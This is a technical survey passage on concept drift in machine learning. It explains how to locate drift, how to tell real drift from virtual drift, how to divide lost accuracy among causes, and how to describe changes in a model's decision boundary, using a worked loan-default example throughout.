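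To find out where the change occurred, they then compute a statistic for each box that Kulldorff had devised for finding unusually dense areas in a population. It is the same distance with only two bins, the box and everything outside it. For two windows of n cases each, with P and Q now standing for the numbers of cases in the box, it is:

K = P × log₂(P / Q) + (n − P) × log₂((n − P) / (n − Q))

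If each group in the loan table were a box, K would be 47 for employed owners and self-employed renters, 31 for employed renters and self-employed owners, and 0 for the retired. But a box containing all the employed would also score 0, because it would hold 500 applicants from each window. An analyst can inspect only the boxes that the tree creates, a limitation that Dasu and colleagues acknowledge. Opposite changes inside a box can cancel, and if a change spans several boxes, the evidence for it is divided among them.

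A more serious weakness is that the cuts depend on neither the shape of the data nor the drift. In one experiment, the correlation between two features changed 99 times, and with windows of 10,000 cases the method caught 97 of the changes in time. After the researchers added eight features that never changed, it caught 65 in time and missed 22 altogether. The likely reason is that, if 10,000 cases are spread evenly, a box drops below 100 cases after seven cuts, so at least three of the ten features never get cut.

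### Comparing each case with its neighbours

The Local Drift Degree, introduced in 2017, does without boxes. For each case, the algorithm finds the k most similar cases in the pooled data and compares how many come from each window:

δ = (later neighbours / size of later window) / (earlier neighbours / size of earlier window) − 1

δ is 0 if the neighbourhood is balanced, positive if cases of this kind became more common and negative if they became rarer. If an applicant's neighbours are the other members of the same group, δ is 0.4 for an employed renter, −0.4 for an employed owner and 0 for a retired applicant.

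To test for significance, the algorithm shuffles the cases between the windows and recomputes δ. With many neighbours and no drift, δ follows a normal distribution around 0, and the algorithm estimates the width of that distribution from the shuffled values. It counts a case as drifting if its δ is far out in either tail.

Each case has its own neighbourhood, so no fixed border can split a changed region. However, which cases count as neighbours depends on the distance measure, and an ordinary one gives all features the same weight. If drift affects two features out of fifty, the nearest neighbours of a case are mostly cases that resemble it in the other 48, so the windows they come from provide little information about the drift.

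### Letting a model form the groups

A simple classifier would use the share of later cases among a case's k nearest neighbours as the probability that the case comes from the later window. Hinder and four colleagues built on this connection in 2022 and proved that most classifiers that output probabilities can localize drift, as *One or two things we know about concept drift* recounts. The domain classifier can therefore be used for localization too, and the boxes and the neighbourhoods are two rather crude classifiers.

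Their score, called informativity, measures how much a case's position reveals about its window. It compares the classifier's prediction for the case with the prediction of a model that ignores the input, using the Kullback-Leibler distance scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For two windows of equal size it comes to:

informativity = 1 + p × log₂ p + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the predicted chance that the case comes from the later window. In the loan data, informativity is 0.02 for the groups with p = 58%, 0.05 for those with p = 38% and 0 for the retired. A case of a kind that occurs in only one window scores 1. With a perfect classifier, informativity is above zero at exactly the points in the minimal drift locus, so the score fits the definition.

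A decision tree trained to predict the window cuts where the windows differ and can ignore features that have nothing to do with the drift. (The loan data are awkward even for a tree. A single cut by employment or by housing leaves both windows equally represented on each side, so a tree that stops when no cut helps would never start.)

The significance test is again a permutation test, with informativity as the statistic. But a model trained on the window labels can find differences that aren't there. A tree that keeps splitting until each leaf holds one case separates even randomly shuffled windows perfectly. The analyst therefore has to form the groups with one part of the data and test them with the rest. If there are 500 cases and the analyst uses half to grow a tree with 20 leaves, each leaf has about 12 of the remaining cases for testing. At least 10 of those 12 must come from the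 same window for a result significant at the 5% level, before any correction for testing 20 leaves. Fewer leaves make the tests more powerful but the groups coarser.

### One ranking for all cases

In their 2026 paper, Hinder and colleagues tried to avoid this trade-off by dropping the tests of separate groups. They use conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels large enough to include the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Here, the label is the window a case came from. For most cases, the set should contain both windows, meaning that the case could have come from either. If the set leaves out one window, similar cases hardly ever come from that window, and the case counts as drifting.

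The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample, which has as many cases as the pooled data but is drawn with replacement, so that some cases appear several times and about 37% not at all.
2. Train a classifier on the sample to predict the window.
3. Take a case that was left out and a window c. Among the other left-out cases that really come from c, count those to which the classifier gives the same or a lower probability of coming from c. Add one to this count, add one to the number of left-out cases from c, and divide. The result is the p-value of the case for window c.
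4. Do the same for the other window and keep the smaller of the two p-values.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every left-out case.
6. Repeat the whole procedure with new bootstrap samples, typically 100 times, and give each case the median of its p-values.

Suppose 90 of the left-out cases come from the later window, and only one of them looks as unlike the later window as the case being tested. Then the p-value for that window is (1 + 1) / (1 + 90), or 2.2%.

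This procedure compares each case with all the left-out cases from a window, not only with the dozen that share its leaf. It uses the left-out cases only to rank a single number, so it needs relatively few of them and leaves most of the data for training. It also works with any classifier that produces scores, including neural networks, which do not sort cases into groups.

In a single round with equal windows and no drift, the smaller of the two p-values falls below 5% for about 10% of cases, since a case can look unusual for either window. A limit of 2.5% would bring this back to 5%. But with 60 cases per window, a bootstrap sample leaves out about 22 from each, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/23, or 4.3%, and no case could meet the limit, however strong the drift. Windows this small are enough to rank cases by how suspicious they look, but not to decide whether drift affected a particular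 case.

### Shifted squares and turned fish

*One or two things we know about concept drift* compared the three older approaches on a very simple drift. In the earlier window, points are spread evenly over a square. In the later window, the square has moved slightly along its diagonal. Points in the overlap of the two squares are unaffected, and all other points are drifting, because their part of the space is empty in one of the windows. With a typical shift of 0.05 times the side of the square, about 10% of the points in each window are drifting. The researchers varied the length of the shift, the number of cases and the number of irrelevant features. They also rotated the data so that detecting the drift required a combination of features.

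Kdq-trees did barely better than chance in every setting, and the Local Drift Degree hardly ever reached an ROC-AUC of 0.6. Model-based localization with random forests came first, but its lead depended on the circumstances:

- **Correlated features.** With windows of 150 cases or more, the forest's performance fell sharply once the data were rotated. Each cut in a tree uses one feature, so a slanted border takes many cuts. The other two methods did equally badly with and without rotation.
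- **Sample size.** More cases helped the forest a great deal on unrotated data and only moderately on rotated data. For kdq-trees, the improvement was small enough to be chance.
- **Irrelevant features.** These hurt every method. The forest coped fairly well on unrotated data, where it could learn which features to ignore. After a rotation the drift is spread over all the features, and there are none to ignore.
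- **Length of the shift.** Performance rose almost in proportion to it.

Two of the three methods nearly failed on two overlapping squares, which is discouraging. The researchers also made the task easier by giving the methods the exact time of the drift. If the lender's change had come halfway through the later window, employed renters would have gone from 250 to 300 instead of 350, and the evidence for a change in that group would be about half as strong. The survey recommends first running a detector that estimates when the change happened, and then using as many cases and as few features as possible.

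Hinder and colleagues moved on to images in their 2026 experiments. For two of the three streams, they picked three image classes at random. One class appeared in both windows, one only in the earlier window and one only in the later. Each window held 60 images, and 10 of the 120 were drifting. One stream used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. The other used NINCO photographs, which an existing neural network first converted into embeddings, lists of numbers that summarize what a picture contains.

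The third stream, Fish-Head, is the one from the first section in which only the direction the fish face changes. Its photographs show ten kinds of thing, including churches, golf balls and the fish, which are tench. Each window has 250 images, and 98 of the 500 in total show a tench and are therefore drifting. Flat boundaries in the embedding space can separate left-facing tench, right-facing tench and everything else. The embeddings therefore contain the information needed to locate the drift, even though every method needed the larger windows to beat chance.

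Across 500 runs per stream, conformal localization did best on all three streams, but the best classifier to use with it varied. Small neural networks worked best on the clothing and NINCO streams, and decision trees worked best on Fish-Head. On Fish-Head, the conformal method with neural networks did worse than the older model-based method with trees. With decision trees, the conformal method did comparatively poorly on the clothing images. An analyst who doesn't already know which regions changed can't tell from these results which classifier to choose.

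The number of bootstrap samples also mattered. On Fish-Head, neural networks stopped improving after about 30 samples, while decision trees kept improving beyond 300 and levelled off at a median ROC-AUC of about 0.90. The comparison of methods used 100 because more would have made the conformal method much slower than the others.

The researchers created the drift in all of these tests, and most of the drifting cases were of a kind that appeared in only one window. The drift in the loan data is weaker, since every group occurs in both windows and no case has an informativity above 0.05. Results on shifted squares and turned fish probably overstate how well the same methods would work on data like this.

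### Why locating drift takes more data than detecting it

A detector can combine evidence from the whole input space, but a localization method needs enough evidence in each region separately. In the loan table, the two windows together contain 600 employed renters. Without drift, about 300 of them would come from the later window, with a standard deviation of 12. The actual number is 350, which is 4.1 standard deviations too many (z = 4.1). With a tenth of the applicants and the same proportions, 35 of 60 would come from the later window. Then z would be only 1.3, and chance alone produces a gap that wide about one time in five.

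Detection also becomes harder with fewer applicants, but not as quickly. The last column of this table gives the p-value of a chi-squared test that uses all six groups at once and checks only whether anything changed.

| Applicants per window | z, employed renters | z, employed owners | p-value, all groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 4.1 | −5.0 | far below 0.1% |
| 240 | 1.8 | −2.2 | 0.5% |
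| 120 | 1.3 | −1.6 | 14% |

With 240 applicants per window, the joint test gives strong evidence that the mix of applicants changed, but the analyst can't confidently name any group that changed. A group would need a z of at least 2.6 in either direction to pass the Bonferroni correction for six tests, and none does. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure doesn't report any group either.

Finer groups make this worse. If a method splits a group evenly in two, the z for each half is about 1.4 times smaller. Ten yes/no features define 1,024 groups, so with 1,200 applicants per window, each group would have an average of two or three people across both windows. All the methods therefore pool similar cases, so they work less well when irrelevant features make it hard to tell which cases are similar.

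Ba's simulation in the previous section fits this pattern, since naming the changed categories took far more cases than detecting the change. The method names any category that accounts for more than 40% of the total evidence of change. At most two categories can each exceed 40%, yet the method reportedly named 2.4 on average with 500 cases, so one of the reported figures must be wrong. The simulation's success rates may therefore be unreliable, but the conclusion that localization needs longer windows than detection still holds because it follows from the earlier arithmetic.

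### Separate detectors for separate clusters

Detecting drift can take less data when looking locally if only a small region has changed. Suppose a model gets 10% of cases wrong, and then its error rate in one group, 5% of all cases, jumps to 30%. Among 1,000 new cases, total errors rise from about 100 to 110, which is well within the range of chance (z = 1.1). Inside the group, errors rise from about 5 to 15 in 50 cases (z = 4.7). The overall error rate dilutes the change because it includes the other 95% of cases. Detectors traditionally assume that drift affects the whole dataset uniformly, so Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024) built artificial data to study this problem in *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections*.

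The local test works here because the group was fixed before the change happened and there are only about twenty groups of that size to watch. It would lose most of its advantage if the analyst had to search thousands of possible groups. Lu and colleagues describe an early approach that takes the groups from the model itself. In a decision tree, each node can track its own error rate, and a leaf that raises an alarm marks a box in the input space where the model has become less accurate.

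*Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (Cabrera Martin, Trovati and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that works with any model. This version sorts the first batch of data into clusters of similar cases, usually five, and assigns every later case to the nearest cluster. Each cluster has its own copy of ADWIN, a standard detector that raises an alarm when the recent error rate differs from the earlier one by more than chance would explain. An alarm in any cluster triggers retraining.

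They compared this with five other strategies on five datasets, including census records, wine ratings and measurements of superconductors. Retraining after every batch on the most recent cases, without any detector, often gave the most accurate predictions. The cluster detectors stayed competitive and reduced retraining by up to 75%, which saves money for an organization that pays for computing time or data labeling. The saving comes from retraining less often. After an alarm, the method doesn't repair only the part of the model that failed, but retrains the model on the whole latest batch and the one before it, whichever cluster raised the alarm.

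The study does not establish whether clusters are a good way to divide the data. Two of the rival strategies were meant to test this by assigning separate detectors to random subsets or fixed blocks of features. But Cabrera Martin and colleagues fed all these detectors the same overall stream of errors, so none could detect a change confined to one part of the data.

The streams were also artificial. The researchers took ordinary datasets with no time order, divided them into clusters, and presented one cluster after another. This changes which inputs arrive but not how outcomes depend on them. A model can still make more errors on such a stream because it has seldom received similar inputs before. An alarm from a cluster's detector therefore shows where the model is failing, but not whether the cause is unfamiliar inputs or a change in how outcomes depend on them.

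## Did the link between inputs and outcomes change, and did that cause the errors?

After the loans in the later window have ended, the lender's analyst finds that 155 of the 1,200 borrowers defaulted, compared with 120 in the earlier window. The lender's model approves everyone, so every default counts as an error, and its error rate has risen from 10% to 12.9%. The analyst already knows that the mix of applicants changed. With the outcomes, the analyst can also check for real drift and estimate how much of the increase it explains.

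### Testing for real drift region by region

Real drift, as the first section explained, is dependence between outcome and time given the input. When there is none:

P(T = later | X = x, Y = y) = P(T = later | X = x) for every x and y

*On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2023) proves that this equation holds exactly when P(Y | X) stays the same. In the loan data, 58.3% of self-employed owners come from the later window, as do 58.3% (35 of 60) of those who defaulted. Among employed renters, 58.3% also come from the later window, but the share is 73.7% (70 of 95) among those who defaulted.

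The simplest test compares outcomes between the two windows within each region. Among employed renters, 25 of 250 (10%) defaulted in the earlier window and 70 of 350 (20%) in the later one. Chance would produce a gap this wide about once in a thousand comparisons, which is convincing even after a Bonferroni correction for six groups. The evidence is weaker for all applicants together, with a p-value of about 2.5%, because the groups that didn't change dilute the difference.

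When the data have no predefined groups, the analyst can again put a drift detector in each leaf of a decision tree. But if a leaf is too coarse, its detector can mistake a change in the inputs for real drift, which is a change in the link between inputs and outcomes. Suppose renters always default at 20% and owners at 10%, and a leaf contains both. If the share of renters in the leaf rises from 50% to 70%, its default rate rises from 15% to 17%, and with enough cases the detector will raise an alarm although there is no real drift.

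Smaller leaves reduce this problem but do not remove it when inputs are continuous. Hinder and colleagues point to a theorem by Shah and Peters, which implies that if a test for real drift limits false alarms for every possible distribution, it has no power to detect real drift. (Tests for changes in P(X) alone do not have this restriction.) The analyst therefore has to assume something about the data, for example that similar applicants repay at similar rates.

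An analyst can also locate drift without leaves by training one model to predict the outcome from the input and a second that also receives the time window. Hinder and colleagues proved that if the models are flexible enough and the measure is squared error, the best model with access to time beats the best model without it exactly when there is real drift. The drift is located at the inputs where the two models' predictions differ. On the loan data, the first model would predict a default rate of 15.8% for employed renters, while the second would predict 10% or 20%, depending on the window. Both would predict 10% for everyone else.

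### Why the error rate is an unreliable guide

Many detectors monitor only the model's error rate instead of making these comparisons. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022), in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning with Concept Drift*, examined when this is justified. They found that a change in the error rate is neither necessary nor sufficient for real drift and doesn't reliably show whether a new model would do better.

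Virtual drift can move the best boundary. Suppose points lie in a square whose coordinates x₁ and x₂ run from −1 to 1, and a point is positive if its coordinates have the same sign. In the earlier window x₁ is always negative, and in the later window it is always positive. The rule never changes, so there is no real drift. But a model that can draw only one straight line does best by labeling the lower half positive in the earlier window and the upper half positive in the later one. The old model, which made no errors in the earlier window, therefore misclassifies every point in the later one.

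Real drift can also leave both the boundary and the error rate unchanged. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of renters and owners. The renters' default rate falls from 20% to 10%, while the owners' rises from 10% to 20%. Most people in each group repay in both windows, so approving everyone remains the best policy, and its error rate stays at 15%.

Suppose a rule predicts every outcome correctly, and then a third of the outcomes start flipping at random. The error rate rises to a third, but the old rule is still the best one available. Now suppose instead that a model gets a quarter of cases wrong because they look exactly like another quarter with the opposite outcome. If the two kinds later become distinguishable, the old model may still be wrong 25% of the time, even though a new model could be perfect.

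| Example | What changed | Old model's error rate | Best possible error rate, later window | Would retraining help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square with one line | P(X) | 0% → 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Renters and owners swap | P(Y given X) | 15% → 15% | 15% | No |
| Outcomes flip at random | P(Y given X) | 0% → 33% | 33% | No |
| Lookalikes become distinguishable | Both | 25% → 25% | 0% | Yes |

The 2023 paper proved that for any class of yes/no models with limited flexibility, some real drift changes neither the best model nor its error rate. The proof works by counting. For example, a model might make a single cut on a line and call everything above it positive. There are 256 ways to label eight points, but only nine places to cut and nine possible numbers of errors, so there are at most 81 combinations. Some different labelings must therefore share the same best model and number of errors,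 and a stream that switches between them has real drift that can't be detected from the error rate.

Hinder and colleagues found in 2022 that if the best achievable error rate stays constant and there are enough data, the old model's error rate rises exactly when retraining would help. Someone who sees only the old model's errors can't check whether the best achievable error rate has stayed constant.

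The 2023 experiments suggest that the problem matters in practice. Hinder and colleagues combined learning methods with error-based detectors in eight ways and tested them on streams with one real drift among several virtual ones. On one artificial dataset, the best combination identified the real drift almost perfectly, with an F-1 of 0.99. On the other five, the best F-1 ranged from 0.19 to 0.73, and many of the errors were false alarms. A detector that monitors the data instead of a model's errors outperformed all eight combinations on two of the six datasets, even though it does not distinguish real drift from virtual drift.

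Knowing which kind of drift occurred also helps the analyst decide whether to keep old data. Old cases remain correct after virtual drift, and a flexible model can learn from both windows. In the 2022 experiments, decision trees and nearest-neighbour models benefited most from keeping the old data after virtual drift, while linear models did not benefit.

### Dividing the blame for lost accuracy

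In the loan data, both kinds of drift occurred and the error rate rose by 2.9 points. The analyst can find out how much each contributed by combining the applicants from one window with the default rates from the other.

| Applicant mix | Default rates | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 10.0% |
| Earlier | Later | 12.1% |
| Later | Earlier | 10.0% |
| Later | Later | 12.9% |

How the 2.9 points are divided depends on which change is applied first. If the default rates change first, they account for 2.1 points and the applicant mix for 0.8. If the mix changes first, the default rates account for all 2.9, because the extra 100 employed renters add errors only if employed renters are riskier than other applicants, and at the earlier rates they are not.

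Neither order is more correct than the other. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, averages the results over all possible orders. It attributes 2.5 points to the default rates and 0.4 to the mix.

*Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) used Shapley values to explain a change in the distribution of a variable. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) used them to explain a change in a model's performance. The answers can be quite different, since a large shift may not affect a particular model and may even help it. Both papers divide the change among mechanisms. A mechanism is the process that determines one variable from its direct causes, for example how employment and housing determine repayment.

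The method of Zhang and colleagues has three steps:

1. Divide the joint distribution into mechanisms.
2. For every subset of mechanisms, estimate the error rate if only that subset had changed.
3. Calculate how much the error rate moves when each mechanism changes, and average this over all orders.

The number of subsets doubles with each mechanism, so ten mechanisms already require 1,024 estimates. For larger problems, Zhang and colleagues use approximations.

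Most of these combinations never occur in reality. For example, no window contains the earlier applicants with the later default rates. Zhang and colleagues estimate the missing error rates by reweighting the earlier cases with domain classifiers. An employed renter is 1.4 times as likely to come from the later window as from the earlier one (350 to 250). For an employed renter who defaulted, the ratio is 2.8 (70 to 25). Dividing 2.8 by 1.4 removes the effect of the applicant mix and leaves a weight of 2, which is correct because the default rate doubled. Counting each of the 25 earlier defaults in this group twice brings the total to 145 out of 1,200, or 12.1%.

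Weighting works only for kinds of cases that occurred in the earlier window. If no students applied until the later window, the analyst would have no earlier students to reweight.

### What the causal graph adds

Dividing the 0.4 points for the applicant mix further requires information from outside the table. If employment influences housing, the mechanisms are P(employment) and P(housing given employment). Only the second changed, so housing receives all 0.4 points. If housing influences employment, the mechanisms are P(housing) and P(employment given housing), and employment receives the 0.4 points.

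A causal graph settles this with arrows from causes to effects. Zhang and colleagues require the user to supply the graph because observational data generally don't reveal which way the arrows point. Like a minimal drift-inducing set, the graph also rules out blaming variables that shifted only because another one did.

The graph can change how we interpret real drift. Suppose 80% of patients with a disease have a fever, compared with 20% of other patients. If 10% of all patients have the disease, a patient with a fever has a 31% chance of having it. If an epidemic raises that share to 30%, the chance rises to 63%. This is real drift by definition because P(Y given X) has changed, even though the disease causes fever as often as before. If the graph has an arrow from disease to fever, the method would attribute the entire change to the spread of the disease.

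### How often does real drift cause the errors?

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced WhyShift, a benchmark that measures how much lost accuracy comes from each kind of change. Earlier benchmarks had concentrated on changes in the inputs, P(X). WhyShift has three datasets from the US census, on income, moving house and public health insurance, plus one on road accidents and one on taxi rides. The researchers used 22 learning methods and more than 86,000 configurations, training models on data from one place or year and testing them on data from another.

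A method similar to the Shapley calculation also divides the lost accuracy between the two causes. It compares the two sets of outcomes on a "shared distribution" of inputs, which gives most weight to cases that are common in both datasets. The difference in errors on this distribution measures the effect of the change in P(Y given X), and the rest of the loss is due to the change in P(X). For the loan table, these are 2.5 and 0.4 points respectively, the same as the Shapley values to one decimal place.

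Accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points in 169 pairs of datasets. In 87% of these pairs (80% according to the paper's introduction), changes in P(Y given X) accounted for more than half of the loss. Most of the comparisons were between states or cities, so this is strong evidence about differences between places. But in the one featured comparison over time, of health insurance in New York in 2010 and 2017, changes in P(Y given X) accounted for only 13% of the loss. Liu and colleagues note that, among the natural shifts, changes in P(X) were prominent only in comparisons over time. The 87% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often real drift is the cause when a model's accuracy falls over time.

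WhyShift also includes a search for the affected regions:

1. Train a domain classifier and use it to weight both datasets toward the shared distribution.
2. Train one model of the outcome on each weighted dataset.
3. Fit a shallow decision tree to the size of the difference between the two models' predictions.
4. Report the leaves where the difference is large.

Both models learn from the same weighted mix of inputs, so a difference between them is more likely to reflect a difference in P(Y given X). The shallow tree turns that difference into a readable rule.

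Liu and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. Its accuracy fell by about ten points from California to Puerto Rico. The search singled out college-educated people in fields such as management, finance, law and education. Adding 250 labeled cases from this region improved the models more than adding 250 random cases from Puerto Rico. The result also made the researchers suspect that language mattered, since such jobs depend on communication and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish. Adding a column for English proficiency reduced the loss to about two points, but it made no significant difference between California and South Dakota. The researchers present the case study as an illustration, not a rigorous test, and they had to think of language themselves.

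Later work supports the main finding and gives little reason to expect a general remedy. In revisions of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (2023) up to August 2025, Wang, Liu and colleagues expanded the same study to eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Changes in P(Y given X) were still the most common kind. Methods designed to withstand shifts did no better than ordinary ones, and choices such as model type mattered more than the settings meant to provide robustness. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes the prevalence of these changes to missing variables and hidden common causes. Its method uses language models to convert table rows into lists of numbers, and can add background information about the setting to make up for some of what the table lacks.

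### From explanations to repairs

*Causal Explanation of Concept Drift*, a 2025 workshop paper published in 2026, aims for explanations that show an engineer where to intervene. In the faulty heater example, a correct causal graph would narrow the shortlist from the dial and the temperature to just the temperature, so the engineer should inspect the heater.

*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) classifies drift by the part of the causal process that changed. It uses structural causal models, which compute each variable from its direct causes and random noise.

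| Type of drift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | A variable with no causes in the graph | More young people apply for loans |
| Endogenous | How a variable depends on its causes | The heater develops a fault |
| Target | How the outcome depends on its causes | Employed renters repay less reliably |
| Confounder | A common cause of an input and the outcome | More patients are severely ill, which affects both treatment and recovery |
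| Structural | Which variables influence which | A new tax starts to affect demand |

To test whether the types of drift produce different patterns, Barboza and colleagues simulated data from three graphs and measured changes in the inputs, in the link between inputs and outcome, and in accuracy. Target drift changed the link but not the distribution of the inputs. Exogenous, endogenous and confounder drift changed both, and their effects on accuracy overlapped. An analyst who sees both measures rise therefore could not tell these three types apart, although Barboza and colleagues consider the patterns distinctive.

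The measured link between inputs and outcome changed under exogenous drift, which should not affect it, so this result looks like an artefact. The researchers estimated the link with logistic regression, which draws straight boundaries, so the cause may be the same as in the example of the square, where virtual drift moved the best line.

The simulations also showed another case in which an error-based alarm can miss real drift. In one graph, the outcome influenced some of the inputs, as a disease influences a blood test result. Target drift then barely reduced accuracy, because the model could still predict the outcome from the inputs it influenced. When the simulation removed the link from the outcome to one of these inputs, accuracy dropped sharply.

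### Assumptions that data cannot check

Zhang and colleagues assume that the causal graph is correct, that it includes every relevant variable and that the mechanisms change independently. Checking these assumptions requires knowledge of how the data came about. Weighting also requires the later cases to resemble the earlier ones closely enough, which an analyst can check with data.

Independence fails if, for example, the lender launches an advertising campaign that attracts more renters and encourages them to borrow more than they can repay. The Shapley calculation has no term for the campaign, so it would still divide the errors between the applicant mix and the default rates, even though the lender couldn't undo one change without the other.

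A missing variable can make a change in the population look like a change in behaviour. Suppose employed renters on permanent contracts always default at 5% and those on temporary contracts at 35%. If the share on temporary contracts rises from one sixth to one half, the group's default rate rises from 10% to 20%, as in the loan table. This is real drift given the recorded features, but virtual drift once the type of contract is included, because the default rate for each type hasn't changed. Barboza and colleagues similarly note that observational data alone can't separate the effects of unobserved common causes from a change in the outcome's own mechanism. The lender could add the type of contract to the application form, but couldn't tell from the existing table that this was the missing column.

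## How can a moved decision boundary be described?

The lender retrains its model on the loans from the later window and refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 15%. The old model predicts 10% for every applicant, so all are approved, but the retrained model predicts 20% for employed renters, so they are refused. The decision boundary, the border between inputs that get different decisions, has moved, and the lender has to explain how it moved to its staff and perhaps a regulator.

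### The disagreement region

The disagreement region is the set of inputs on which the old model f and the new model g decide differently:

{x : f(x) ≠ g(x)}

| Group | Later applicants | In the drift locus? | Old model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed renters | 350 | Yes | Approves | Refuses |
| Employed owners | 150 | Yes | Approves | Approves |
| Self-employed renters | 150 | Yes | Approves | Approves |
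| Self-employed owners | 350 | Yes | Approves | Approves |
| Retired renters | 100 | No | Approves | Approves |
| Retired owners | 100 | No | Approves | Approves |

Employed renters make up 29% of later applicants, while the drift locus covers 83%. Most of the locus consists of groups that became more or less common but still default at 10%, so the model's decisions for them don't need to change. Even real drift can leave every decision unchanged, as the previous section showed.

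The disagreement region can also extend beyond the drift locus. Suppose the lender's model can use only housing. Among later renters, 95 of 600 (15.8%) defaulted, so the retrained model would refuse all renters, including the 100 retired renters, whose number and repayment rate have not changed. The lender therefore needs the drift locus to decide which old records to discard, and the disagreement region to identify who now gets a different answer.

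Measuring disagreement requires no outcomes, because the analyst can run both models on the same applicants. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2022), in *Agnostic Explanation of Model Change based on Feature Importance*, use the expected discrepancy:

Δ(f, g) = E[|f(x) − g(x)|]

If 1 stands for refusal and 0 for approval, this is the share of applicants for whom the decision changed. It depends on who applies: the same two models disagree on 29% of later applicants but only 21% of earlier ones. Muschalik and colleagues call such a change in outputs semantic. A change is merely syntactic if, for example, a decision tree gets entirely new cuts but makes the same decisions. (With language models, even one version can disagree with itself from one run to the next.)

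In *Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations*, Artelt, Hinder and colleagues (2021) consider the region where the old and new models disagree an obvious but not always informative starting point. After a small update, it may contain only a few cases, with little in common. Two models can also agree on every test case for different reasons, and then disagree on a new case. Some methods therefore describe the region itself, and others describe how the models reach their decisions.

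### Rules for where two models disagree

The domain classifier predicts which window a case came from. Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*, train a similar classifier to predict whether two models disagree. Their method, DeltaXplainer, has four steps:

1. Pool the training data of both models.
2. Run both models on every case, and label it 1 if their decisions differ and 0 if they agree.
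3. Train a decision tree to predict this label.
4. Turn each branch that predicts disagreement into a rule, and merge repeated conditions on the same feature.

On the loan data, the result is a single rule, "employed and renting". A tree finds it easily, although a tree trained to tell the windows apart failed on the same data. All the disagreements are among employed renters, so splitting on either feature helps immediately.

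The analyst sets one parameter, the smallest number of cases allowed in a leaf. Small leaves produce many narrow rules and large leaves produce a few broad ones. To measure the trade-off, Rida and colleagues took streams of 10,000 cases and altered the second part of each. They trained one random forest on the first part and another on both parts. Precision and recall measure how well the rules pick out the cases on which the two forests disagree. These are the average results for the Australian electricity data.

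| Simulated drift | Smallest leaf | Number of rules | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt shift | 1 case | 45.0 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Abrupt shift | 2.5% of cases | 3.4 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Abrupt shift | 10% of cases | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Shuffled values | 1 case | 549.6 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Shuffled values | 2.5% of cases | 12.1 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Added noise | 1 case | 61.5 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
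| Added noise | 1% of cases | 2.0 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Added noise | 10% of cases | 0 | – | – |

After an abrupt shift, cutting the description from 45 rules to three or four lowered recall by only three points. After shuffling, 550 rules covered no more of the disagreements than 12 did, and both lists missed about half. Noise scatters small disagreements over the input space, and no setting produced rules that described them well.

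The main weakness of this approach is that it can miss rare disagreements. On synthetic loan applications with added noise, the rules caught at most 12% of the disagreements even though the tree was 99% accurate. The two models nearly always agreed, so a tree could be accurate by almost always predicting agreement. A large minimum leaf size can also eliminate a perfect rule. After an abrupt shift in the same data, one two-condition rule covering 6.4% of cases caught every disagreement with no false positives. When each leaf had to hold at least 10% of cases, nine runs out of ten produced no rule.

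The abrupt shifts were also unusually easy to describe. One rule for the synthetic loans covers 101 applicants who earn more than 170,824 and are over 129 years old. The simulated drift pushed ages far outside their normal range. This left a clean gap between cases from before and after the drift, which is rare when drift is real.

A rule can accurately show where the models disagree, but the features in it may not be the reason they disagree. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) gives an example from breast cancer data where two rules picked out nearly the same patients (an overlap of 0.987). One rule used the variation in the tumour's radius, while the other used the variation in its area and a product of two other measurements. An analyst who saw the first rule before an update and the second after it could wrongly conclude that the model had changed its criteria.

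If the cases already have meaningful categories, the analyst can skip the search for rules. *TRACER* (2026) describes a system in which a cheap classifier handles some requests and passes the rest to a language model. Each time the system refits the classifier, it reports how the share of requests the classifier handles has changed in each category. The paper credits this idea to DeltaXplainer.

### Differences in feature attributions

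An attribution is a score for how much one feature contributed to a model's output for one case. Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, subtract the old model's attributions from the new model's:

Δφⱼ(x) = φⱼ(new model, x) − φⱼ(old model, x)

They compute attributions by occlusion, which means replacing a feature with a baseline value, such as its average, and measuring how far the model's score falls.

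In the loan data, comparing occlusion attributions can overstate the change in risk. Suppose the score is the predicted risk and the baseline is a self-employed owner. The old model predicts 10% whatever the features, so both attributions are zero. The new model predicts 20% for an employed renter, and replacing either employment or housing with its baseline value lowers this to 10%, so each feature gets 10 points. The attributions rise by 20 points in total but the risk rises by only 10, because the increase requires both features and occlusion counts it once for each.

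Employed renters are as common as self-employed owners in the later window, so they would be an equally reasonable baseline. But replacing an employed renter's features with the baseline values then leaves them the same, so both attributions are zero and the method finds no change in the only group whose decision changed. It instead finds changes for employed owners and self-employed renters, whose decisions stayed the same.

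Hemmat and Fatemi average two baselines where they can and add checks against misleading results. The conservation error is the average gap between the summed changes in attributions and the actual change in score. This gap is 10 points for the employed renter with the first baseline. Coupling is the correlation across cases between the total size of the attribution changes and the size of the change in score. They compared 45 pairs of models, using three pairs of settings for each of five model types on each of three datasets.

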